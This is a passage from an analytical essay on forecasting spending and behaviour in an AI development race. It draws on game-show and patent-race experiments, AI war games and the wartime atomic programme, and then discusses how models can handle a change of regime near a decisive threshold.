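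The perceived prize in an AI race may therefore not rise at the same rate as the real one. Executives who have discussed trillion-dollar markets for years might treat another large increase as normal, then react sharply to an event that changes what they compare the prize with.

Finalists could talk before choosing, and those who explicitly promised to split were 31 percentage points more likely to split. But hearing such a promise did not make the other finalist more likely to split. A selfish player has no reason to respond to a promise in this game, because stealing pays at least as well whatever the other player does. Promises might have more effect in a race where each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

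Large sums do not make people purely selfish, either. *Standing united or falling divided?* (Van Dolder, van den Assem and colleagues, 2015) examines a game show in which three contestants bargain over unequal shares of a large jackpot. Contestants who had contributed more to the jackpot claimed larger shares, conceded less and took home more.

### Patent races in the laboratory

In patent-race experiments, players pay for progress toward a finish line, and the first to reach it wins a prize. The rules resemble those of an AI race, but the prizes are small. Experimenters usually vary how close the players are to the finish or to each other, rather than the size of the prize.

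Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, ran 470 races with 94 people. In each round, both players choose an effort of 0, 1 or 2 and gain that many points. Each gains an extra point if both invest, which represents learning from a rival. The first to reach 16 points wins the equivalent of five Canadian dollars, minus the cost of the effort. In theory, tied players should both choose 2. Once one player is at least two points ahead, the other should give up, and the leader can then save money by choosing 1. These predictions don't depend on the distance to the finish, so half of the races started at or near 0 points and the other half at or near 8:

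| Position in the round | Effort predicted by theory | Average effort, long races | Average effort, short races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 2 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1 if ahead by two or more | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0 if behind by two or more | 0.84 | 0.96 |

The order of the three positions matches the theory, but players who were behind kept investing. This is partly because some were only one point behind, where continued effort is consistent with the theory. Effort was 13 percent higher overall in the short races, but only in sessions that began with them, so the difference may reflect practice more than distance.

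In long races, players who were behind averaged 1.10 if they played these races first and 0.59 if they had already played five short ones. People seem to learn with practice to give up when they are losing. The leaders of AI labs will get no practice rounds at the decisive threshold, so the behavior of beginners may be the better guide to how they will act.

Other experiments support the theory less well. In Daniel Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2001), tied players invested more near the finish, as predicted. But investment generally rose as players progressed, so the tie may not have been the reason. The theory also predicts that leaders will invest more than their followers, but they did so only when the followers were far behind.

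Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2008), in *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races*, ran an experiment on races that continue indefinitely and offer many prizes. In theory, a small change in the parameters can decide whether rivals keep competing or one of them gains a lasting lead. The players' strategies changed far less with the parameters than the theory predicts. They invested most when the race was close, and in most versions of the experiment one player gained a lasting lead.

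Breitmoser and colleagues explained much of this behavior with a quantal response model, in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, especially when the options are nearly equal. In a common version, the probability of choosing option A over option B is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is A's advantage relative to the amount of noise in the decision. As d rises from −1 to 1, the probability rises from 27 to 73 percent. For a perfect optimizer, it would jump from 0 to 100 percent as A's advantage passed zero. A race model that assumes perfect optimization may therefore predict too sudden a switch between racing and pacing, even if it puts the cutoff in the right place.

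An experiment by Philippe Aghion and others, which Kassab and Xie summarize, comes closest to raising the stakes of a race, because fiercer competition in the product market makes getting ahead of a rival more valuable. When the experimenters increased competition, players who were level with their rival invested more and those who were behind invested less. A single reaction function fitted to both groups would have hidden these opposite responses.

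Cooperation also depends on the stage of the race. Silipo (2005), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Patent Races*, let players choose between joint and independent research. The theory predicts that tied firms will cooperate to the end if they can share the market afterward. If they will later compete for the same customers, they should cooperate at first and break their agreement in the last stage. Firms more than a step apart should never cooperate. The results of 86 races supported these predictions, though less clearly than the theory suggested. An analyst who watched only the early rounds could have mistaken a temporary agreement for a lasting one.

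### War games about advanced AI

War games let researchers observe people who know about AI as they face choices that no lab or government has yet had to make. *Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which two teams represent governments and two represent technology companies. In each turn, the teams choose policies and divide their research effort, openly or in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

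Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, draw on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had between 8 and 12 players. Their account suggests that behavior changed as the teams approached the final technology:

| | Earlier turns | Near the final technology |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Mostly spying and stealing research | Often decisive |
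| Military force | Seldom important | One way for the runner-up to stop the leader |
| Companies and safety | Urged governments to take safety seriously | Cut corners, or rushed to fill gaps in safety work |
| Companies and governments | Informal national alliances | Partnerships, or nationalization, especially in China |

In quite a few games, the team or alliance in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one party defected. No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Some groups did pause at an earlier stage, and those games often ended better.

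A model fitted to the early turns would not have predicted the attacks or the changes in who made the decisions. It might also have overestimated the companies' caution, because early on they talked about safety without having to give up a victory for it.

The absence of any delay is weaker evidence than it seems, because the players had nothing of their own at risk and no one would actually die from a bad dice roll. Each team also had to meet victory conditions before a fixed end, which gave it a reason to gamble in the last turn. By contrast, OpenAI shelved a model over safety in September 2026, though that model would not have decided the race.

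The players were not a random sample either. Most groups heard about the game by word of mouth and were already interested in AI, and all five conference games took place at effective altruism events, where many attendees worry about AI risk. Such players might be unusually cautious, which would make their refusal to delay more striking, but they may also have played executives as more reckless than real ones are. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even American players struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties.

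The evidence also comes from the recollections of three facilitators, who helped design the game and co-wrote the paper. They filled out written records for only 17 of the 43 games, so most of the findings are given as "often" or "in quite a few games" rather than as counts, and a modeler can't turn them into probabilities.

RAND, an American research organization, runs a different kind of exercise, in which participants act as the president's senior security advisers and recommend a response to a crisis. Girven reports 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), four groups faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), ten groups, with 119 participants in all, faced a pandemic caused by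 a virus that AI had helped to create.

Some of these participants were senior officials, so they resembled the real decision-makers more than most *Intelligence Rising* players did. Repeating a scenario also shows how much the advice varies from group to group. But all the participants advise the same government, so the exercises show less about how rivals respond to each other. A race modeler would learn more by randomly assigning groups different stakes. Half the groups could be told that the loser of the race would be able to catch up, and the other half that it never would. Any systematic difference in their choices would then come from the stakes, although the choices would still have no real consequences.

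### American atomic research from 1939 to 1945

The US government did face enormous stakes when it developed the atomic bomb. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs and hinting at German interest in them. Roosevelt set up an advisory committee, and in February 1940 the Army and Navy gave $6,000 for experiments at Columbia University. Columbia received a further contract for $40,000 that November.

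In the summer of 1941, while American scientists still disagreed about whether an atomic bomb was practical, Britain's MAUD Committee concluded that it was. The committee estimated that about 25 pounds of the uranium isotope U-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, received a draft of the findings in July and took them to Roosevelt in October. By the end of 1945, the United States had spent about $1.9 billion on the bomb project.

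An analyst at the end of 1940 could have used the two Columbia awards to make very different forecasts of spending from 1941 to 1945. Repeating the $40,000 contract every year gives $200,000, which is too low by a factor of almost 10,000. Assuming that spending would keep growing 6.7-fold a year, as it had from the first award to the second, gives $620 million.

The growth forecast would have looked accurate in 1941. It predicted $267,000 for that year, and by November the government had approved uranium projects worth about $300,000. But it predicted only $1.8 million for 1942 and $12 million for 1943, whereas in June 1942 Roosevelt approved a plan to spend about $90 million in a single fiscal year. Two data points were too few to justify the forecast, and its early success would have given false confidence in it.

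To predict spending on the bomb, a structural model would have needed more than the new belief that a bomb was feasible. The MAUD Committee estimated that a plant that could make three bombs a month would cost £5 million, or about $20 million. An analyst who used that figure would have predicted a large increase in spending, but the prediction would still have been too low by a factor of nearly 100. The plants cost far more than expected. The Americans also decided in 1942 to develop several ways of producing bomb material at once, because nobody knew which would work first. The way they chose projects had changed along with the budget, because speed now mattered more than money.

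The MAUD findings abruptly changed some of officials' beliefs, but they do not explain the whole increase. American laboratories were also making discoveries, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Einstein's letter shows that fear of a German bomb was there from the start, so the first grant was small because officials doubted that anyone could build a bomb soon, not because they saw little value in winning. In the earlier data-center example, this would correspond to a low probability p rather than a small prize V.

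Germany had the same basic physics, since scientists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. But in early 1942, the German army concluded that uranium research would not produce a weapon in time to affect the war, and gave up control of most of it. Germany spent roughly 8 million reichsmarks on its program, or about $2 million, a thousandth of the American total. Historians still disagree about how much the small effort was due to scientific errors, scarce resources or a lack of enthusiasm among the scientists. Soviet spies obtained the MAUD findings in 1941, but the Soviet Union did not begin an all-out program until after the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945.

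A decision rule based on fear of Germany would also have failed to predict what the Manhattan Project did late in the war. In November 1944, American investigators found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The project did not slow down, although the physicist Joseph Rotblat left it because the German threat had gone. By then the United States had built the expensive plants and was still fighting Japan. The United States responded much more strongly to fear of a German bomb than to learning that Germany was far behind.

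Cooperation between the Allies weakened as well. Britain was ahead in 1941 and hesitated when Roosevelt suggested a joint effort. By January 1943 the Americans had overtaken Britain and sharply restricted what they shared with it. They resumed part of the exchange after an agreement that August.

### Which findings carry over to an AI race

None of these settings closely matches an AI race. A television contestant decides alone and will probably never meet the other finalist again, whereas a lab has a board, investors and years of dealings with its rivals. Players in Kassab and Xie's races could see each other's exact progress, while labs keep their best models private. The atomic program was comparable in scale and secrecy, but it is a single case, and a world war affected every decision. Because of these differences, none of the numbers can be applied to labs. For example, the 45 percent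 cooperation rate among game-show finalists can't be used to estimate how many labs would pause.

A qualitative finding deserves more trust if it appears in settings with different weaknesses. The best-supported finding is that behavior can stay the same over a narrow range of stakes and still change greatly outside it. Bargaining hardly changed between $10 and $100 but did change when the stakes reached a year's income. The reverse happened in *Golden Balls*, where behavior changed sharply among small jackpots and then leveled off. Because this finding concerns extrapolation from limited data, it holds whoever the players are, although the direction and size of the change depend on them.

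Agreements between rivals also seem to weaken near the finish. This happened in Silipo's races, where people played for money but had no expertise in AI, and in *Intelligence Rising*, where many players had the expertise but no money at stake. The wartime restrictions on sharing with Britain fit the pattern, although Britain and the United States were allies and the American lead had also grown. A modeler should not assume that an agreement that held in the early stages will hold at the threshold. Silipo's theory suggests that rivals could address this problem by settling in advance how they will share the gains.

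The evidence on rivals' positions is more mixed. In several experiments, competitors tried hardest when they were close together, but the results differ on whether leaders try harder than followers. Followers in Kassab and Xie's races kept investing when, in theory, they should have stopped, and runners-up in the war games sometimes attacked. Germany never made an all-out effort, perhaps because its leaders did not know that they were losing. A race model should therefore allow a lab that has fallen behind to keep racing, give up or try to stop the leader, depending on what it believes about the gap.

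## Building the change of behavior into the model and reporting the result

A modeler who expects labs to behave differently near the decisive threshold can write that change into the model. For example, in the two-lab contest used earlier, each lab in equilibrium spends a quarter of what it thinks the prize is worth, so it spends 10 for a prize of 40 and 40 for a prize of 160. The modeler has to decide when the labs move from spending 10 to spending 40 and whether they anticipate the change.

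### A fixed trigger

The simplest method is a trigger, a condition that switches actors from one decision rule to another. For example, each lab might spend 10 units until AI can do half of its research, and 40 from then on. Readers can easily find such an assumption and try a different one. But past data supply only the 10, so the modeler has to get the threshold and the later spending level elsewhere. The labs in such a model also never anticipate the switch, even when their own research is bringing it closer.

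Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, forecasts how quickly AI could transform the economy, using a model in which a trigger speeds up investment. The main output is takeoff time, the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of the world's cognitive work and AI that could readily automate all of it. "Readily" means that organizations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. Investment grows at about its recent pace until AI could readily automate 6 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. Investors and governments then "wake up" to what AI could be worth. Annual growth in resources rises from about 4 to 17 percent for hardware research and from about 20 to 25 percent for software research. The share of the world's computing power used for the largest training run also climbs steeply to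 a cap.

The 6 percent is a best guess. Davidson's summary does not derive it but refers readers to the model's website for the reasoning behind its inputs. A companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, equates 6 percent of cognitive tasks with $3 trillion a year of economic impact, which is 6 percent of the roughly $50 trillion the world pays for labor. But the post uses this figure in a different argument and does not give it as the source of the trigger. According to Davidson's fuller *Takeoff speeds report*, the world would wake up at the latest when AI was producing tens of trillions of dollars a year, and probably much earlier, after impressive demonstrations.

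The *Takeoff speeds report* bases its growth rates after the trigger mostly on other industries. For instance, it assumes that world spending on computing grows by 22 percent a year, the average of three rough ranges based on the chipmaker TSMC's revenue, wartime munitions production, and the time it takes to build a chip factory. The report calls its numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". They are still a better answer to the Lucas critique than an extrapolation of AI spending at the time, because some of them come from periods when demand had suddenly jumped.

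Moving the trigger mainly changes dates. If it comes three years later, spending on hardware research grows 13 points a year more slowly during the delay and ends up 32 percent lower, while spending on software research ends up 14 percent lower. Takeoff time changes less, because it is measured from 20 percent, which comes after the trigger. Davidson does not rank the trigger among the seven most important parameters for takeoff speed. However, Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, from the group that coded the model, calls the sensitivity analysis "superficial". A trigger above 20 percent would matter more, because takeoff would then begin while spending was still growing at the slower pace.

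The effect also depends on how much room is left for investment to grow. In the model, hardware improves slowly because it depends on cumulative research, so after waking up, developers can respond fastest by putting more of the world's chips into a single training run. Davidson estimated in 2023 that this share could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but that by 2030 it could grow only by a factor of 10 to 100. A late awakening would therefore cause a smaller jump.

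The date of waking up can move for reasons unrelated to investors, such as how hard the last tasks are to automate. In the model's code, the computing power needed for the easiest tasks depends on the gap between the requirements for 20 percent and full automation. If full automation needs 1,000 times more computing power than Davidson's best guess, and 20 percent automation needs the same as before, the code cuts the requirement for automating 5 percent of tasks by a factor of about 12. The world then wakes up roughly two and a half years sooner.

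Davidson acknowledges that the model leaves out actors' incentives to invest and relies on "hacky assumptions" about investment before and after the world wakes up. No actor in the model compares the cost of chips with the value of winning, so an analyst cannot use it to work out how a treaty or an accident would move the trigger. *GATE*, described earlier, replaces the trigger with a planner who looks ahead when choosing how much to invest, but it has no rival firms.

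Investment has since grown faster than Davidson expected. Capital spending by the five technology firms discussed earlier rose about fivefold from 2023 to 2026, counting the firms' forecasts for 2026. That is 54 percent a year with continuous compounding, which is how Davidson measures growth. The *Takeoff speeds report* said that growth above 40 percent a year in world spending on computing would be surprising even after waking up. The comparison is rough, because the firms' spending includes buildings, while Davidson counted only chips and excluded any rise in their price.

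The timing is more of a problem for the trigger. Davidson judged in a 2023 companion post that AI could not readily automate even 1 percent of cognitive tasks, yet the surge in spending began in 2024. Either the share of tasks AI could automate rose from under 1 percent to 6 percent in about a year, or investors moved before the trigger. Davidson concedes that the percentage would be hard to measure, so the first possibility remains open. The second is more likely, because companies have to order data centers well before they need them. A different percentage would not fix this, because the trigger depends on what AI can do now, and investors were responding to what they thought it would do later.

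### A hidden regime

A modeler who does not know when behavior will change can let the model switch between regimes at random. In 1989 the economist James Hamilton published a method for estimating such a model when nobody observes the regime directly. He applied it to American output from 1951 to 1984. The economy grew by about 1.2 percent a quarter in one regime and shrank by about 0.4 percent in the other. The growing regime had a 90 percent chance of lasting into the next quarter, and the shrinking regime had a 76 percent chance. The method estimates the probability that each quarter belonged to each regime, and the recessions it found closely matched the official dates.

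In a race model, the two regimes could be ordinary competition and competition for a decisive prize. Suppose a lab's spending averages 10 in the ordinary regime and 40 in the decisive one, with a standard deviation of 10 in both. Each year there is a 20 percent chance that the decisive regime begins, and once it begins it stays. An analyst who is sure that last year was ordinary starts with a 20 percent probability that this year is decisive. If the lab then spends 30, which is about 4.5 times as likely in the decisive regime, the probability rises to 53 percent. A second year at 30 raises it to 88 percent. If the lab had spent 20 in the first year, the probability would have fallen to 5 percent.

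This method handles uncertainty about timing well and lets an analyst revise the forecast gradually instead of declaring a break. Hamilton could estimate what a recession looked like because the data included several, but a record that ends before the decisive threshold contains no decisive regime. The 40 therefore has to come from a theory of the contest, and the 20 percent from the modeler's judgment. Even if the annual chance of a switch were 50 percent, there would be a 6 percent chance of seeing none in four years, so a short record with no switch does little to narrow the range.

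### Actors who see the change coming

A modeler who thinks the decisive regime has a 20 percent chance of starting each year should ask whether the labs think so too. In Lucas's own examples, a government permanently changes its policy and nobody had thought it possible. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, repeat an objection that several economists had made to these examples, which is that people who have lived through one change of regime will expect that another could happen. In Leeper and Zha's model, the public knows that monetary policy can switch between low and high money growth, but it doesn't know which regime is in force and infers the odds from the money growth it observes. Its decisions in each regime therefore already account for the possibility of the other.

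Foresight can move much of the change in behavior to before the threshold. Suppose two labs have to spend this year on capability that they will use next year, when they will learn whether the prize is 40 or 160. If they put the chance of the larger prize at p, the expected prize is 40 + 120p, and each lab spends a quarter of that, or 10 + 30p:

| Chance that the prize will be 160 | Spending by labs that react at a trigger | Spending by labs that look ahead |
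|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 10 | 16 |
| 50% | 10 | 25 |
| 80% | 10 | 34 |
| 100% | 40 | 40 |

If the chance rises gradually, labs that look ahead never make a sudden jump. An analyst can easily misread their early data. An analyst who sees spending of 16 and assumes the labs know the prize will infer that it is worth 64 and predict 16 again next year, but the labs will spend either 10 or 40.

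Labs that look ahead do not always spend more. A lab might wait if it expects much better chips next year, and what happens at the threshold will not affect spending whose benefits wear out before then. Labs that expect a government to freeze AI development at some level of capability might hurry to get ahead first. A model in which the trigger comes as a surprise leaves out all of these reactions.

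A forward-looking model is the hardest to build, because the modeler has to specify what each lab expects, what it thinks its rival expects, and how those beliefs change with the news. The modeler then solves it backward from the threshold, so if both racing and pacing are possible there, the labs' behavior today depends on which one they expect. Full foresight is also a strong assumption about people who have never been through such a change. A practical compromise is to solve the model twice, once assuming the change surprises the labs and once assuming they foresee it. In the table, the two versions differ by 6 when the chance of a decisive prize is 20 percent and by 24 when it is 80 percent, so the assumption about foresight matters most just before the threshold.

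### Reporting a forecast that may expire

Suppose a modeler settles on the surprise version, in which each lab spends 10 in the ordinary regime and 40 in the decisive one, with a 20 percent chance each year that the ordinary regime ends for good. The chance that it lasts three years is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent. A forecast that assumes the ordinary regime continues is therefore about as likely as not to apply by then:

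| Years ahead | Chance that the ordinary regime still holds | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 16.0 |
| 2 | 64% | 20.8 |
| 3 | 51% | 24.6 |
| 5 | 33% | 30.2 |
| 10 | 11% | 36.8 |

Neither regime produces spending of 24.6. Leeper and Zha similarly argue that fitting one equation to data from several regimes blends the regimes' decision rules into a combination they call "systematically wrong".

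The average can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a government institute that evaluates new AI systems needs one unit of capacity for each unit that a lab spends. An official who saw only the average for the third year would build capacity of 25, which is 15 too much if the ordinary regime lasts and 15 too little if it ends. An official who knew both outcomes might start with capacity of 10 and arrange to add 30 quickly. The average is useful when only the expected total matters, as it might for an insurer that covers many unrelated projects. But the labs are all in the same race, so the forecast errors for different labs would not cancel out.

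The modeler should report both outcomes and what each depends on:

- If the labs continue to see a prize of about 40, each spends 10.
- If they come to see a prize of 160 and can buy all the chips they want, each spends 40.
- If they see a prize of 160 but suppliers can provide only 25 units to each lab at the old price, each spends 25.

The probabilities belong in a separate statement, because they rest on different evidence. If the annual chance of a switch is 10 percent instead of 20, the ordinary regime has a 73 percent chance of lasting three years. At 40 percent, it has a 22 percent chance. A reader who disagrees with the modeler about timing can change the probabilities and keep the spending forecasts.

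Reports of larger models can also keep these parts separate. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which accompanies Davidson's model, charts both when the world is likely to wake up and when AI could automate all cognitive work. A report should also identify the version of the model behind a number. The *Description* gives a median of 2045 for full automation and 3.6 years for takeoff, while Davidson's summary gives 2043 and 2.9 years.

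### Bounds and tests of the assumptions

Sometimes a modeler can't defend any particular number for how actors will behave once the stakes become decisive. The economist Charles Manski has argued since the late 1980s that researchers in this position should report the range of answers consistent with the data and show how each added assumption narrows it. This approach is called partial identification, because the data rule out some values but don't leave just one.

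In an invented example, records from the ordinary regime show that labs go ahead with a planned training run 90 percent of the time after an internal safety warning. An analyst wants to know how likely a lab is to go ahead three years from now. There is a 51 percent chance that the records will still apply then, which contributes 0.51 × 0.9, or 46 percent, to the probability that the lab goes ahead. The records don't cover the other 49 percent, the chance that labs will be in the new regime. If labs in that regime always stopped, the overall probability of going ahead would be 46 percent, and if they never stopped, it would be 95 percent.

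The analyst can narrow this range by assuming how labs' willingness to go ahead will change. If a larger prize makes them at least as willing as they are now, the range is 90 to 95 percent. If greater danger makes them at most as willing, it is 46 to 90 percent. Both assumptions are plausible, and the ranges overlap only at 90 percent. An analyst who reports a precise 93 percent has assumed that labs will become more willing, and the report should show readers where that assumption enters the model.

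Many models of choice also assume a distribution for the influences on a lab's decision that the analyst cannot observe, such as who was in the room. Suppose a lab goes ahead if its advantage from doing so, plus these unobserved influences, is above zero. Under the common logistic assumption, the advantage must be about 2.2 for the lab to go ahead in the observed 90 percent of cases. If greater danger lowers the advantage by 2, the lab goes ahead 55 percent of the time. With a normal distribution of the same spread, the answer is 57 percent. With no assumption about the distribution, it could be anywhere from 0 to 90 percent.

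In 2023 the economists Timothy Christensen and Benjamin Connault published a method that falls between assuming one exact distribution and assuming none. It considers every distribution within a chosen distance of the assumed one, keeps those under which the model still fits the data, and finds the lowest and highest forecasts they allow. The analyst then increases the distance until the conclusion fails. In the example, the claim that labs would go ahead more than half the time still holds when a normal distribution replaces the logistic one. But the original forecast is only five points above one half, so a fairly small departure of another kind could overturn the claim.

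Fitting every alternative to the data matters in simpler tests too. In the contest between two labs, if effort has half as much effect on the odds and the analyst doubles the assumed prizes to match today's spending, the forecast for a fourfold rise in the prize stays at 40. Without this refitting, the forecast would fall to 20 and look fragile, but only because the test used a combination of assumptions that the data already rule out.

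### When a policy is small enough

Many policy questions do not require a model of the decisive regime. Leeper and Zha divide the effect of a policy into two parts. The direct effect is what happens if people's beliefs about the regime don't change. The "expectations-formation effect" is the further change that occurs if the policy makes people think the regime has shifted, which is the effect Lucas warned about. If the second effect is small, an ordinary fitted model will give a good forecast.

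Leeper and Zha's test compares the direct effect of a proposed policy with the usual variation in such effects within the regime. An effect well below two standard deviations counts as modest, because people have seen movements of that size before and have little reason to change their beliefs. Leeper and Zha found that many actions the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest by this standard, and that some of them still have economically important effects.

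In their model, a small policy that lasts is more likely to upset the forecast than a large one that ends quickly. Suppose, for example, that AI chip prices differ from their trend by about 10 percent in a typical quarter, independently from one quarter to the next. A 15 percent surcharge for a single quarter is 1.5 standard deviations, which is unusual but not extraordinary. A 5 percent surcharge over 16 quarters adds up to 80 percentage points. Random variation over the same period typically adds up to 10 × √16, or 40 points, so the smaller surcharge comes to 2 standard deviations. By then, labs would probably have concluded that the government's policy had changed.

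By this standard, a fitted model can be used for a brief rise in chip prices, a delay of a few weeks in a data-center permit, or a small research subsidy, if labs have experienced similar changes. A permanent tax is a borderline case that depends on its size. A binding limit on training runs, a merger of the leading labs, a government takeover and a treaty to pause are all large, because the data contain nothing like them and each would change what the labs expect from one another.

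The test can be misleading when a policy conveys information. In Leeper and Zha's model, people learn about the regime only from the growth of the money supply, but labs also learn from what officials say and which powers they use. In June 2026 the American government forced the withdrawal of two Anthropic models. The withdrawal lasted less than three weeks, so its direct effect on the company may have been modest. But it also showed every lab that the government was willing to use export controls in this way, which could have changed their expectations much more. Leeper and Zha also warn of the opposite error, since a policy that fails the test may do little damage to the forecast if the two regimes are nearly alike.

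Other changes can also invalidate a forecast of a modest policy's effects. If the ordinary regime has a 20 percent chance of ending each year for reasons unrelated to the policy, an estimate of a small subsidy's effect has only a 51 percent chance of still applying in the third year.

### A reviewer's checklist

Someone reviewing a race model can look for these signs that its results rely on unchanged behavior:

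- The modeler fitted a spending share, growth rate or reaction function to recent years and kept it the same in scenarios with transformative AI.
- The model has no input for the perceived prize or the perceived danger, so nobody can raise the stakes and solve it again.
- The stakes rise in a scenario, but the number of players, their identities and what they know about each other stay the same.
- The modeler thinks a change of regime is likely, but the labs in the model never expect it.
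- A trigger has one value, with no source and no alternatives.
- The sensitivity tests vary the technology and hold the labs' choices fixed.
- The main evidence for a forecast beyond the threshold is a close fit to data from before it.
- The headline result is an average of scenarios in which the labs behave in different ways.

None of these is fatal by itself. A fixed spending share does no harm in a forecast for the next two quarters, for example. The reviewer should compare the signs with what the modeler claims:

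| Claim | Whether a model fitted to present behavior can support it |
|---|---|
| Labs will spend about this much next year | Yes, as long as the regime lasts |
| A brief rise in chip prices will cut purchases by this much | Yes, if prices have varied that much before for unrelated reasons |
| Labs expect little from AI and feel no pressure from rivals | The model can reject this claim, because it conflicts with what they spend |
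| Labs will spend four times as much if the prize is four times as large | Only with a theory of the contest, and with evidence that supplies will allow it |
| A limit on training runs will slow every lab | Only with a model of how each lab would respond to the others |
| Labs will race, or will hold back, at the decisive threshold | No, because the same early data can fit both |
| The present regime has a particular chance of ending each year | No, because a short record without a change fits many different values |
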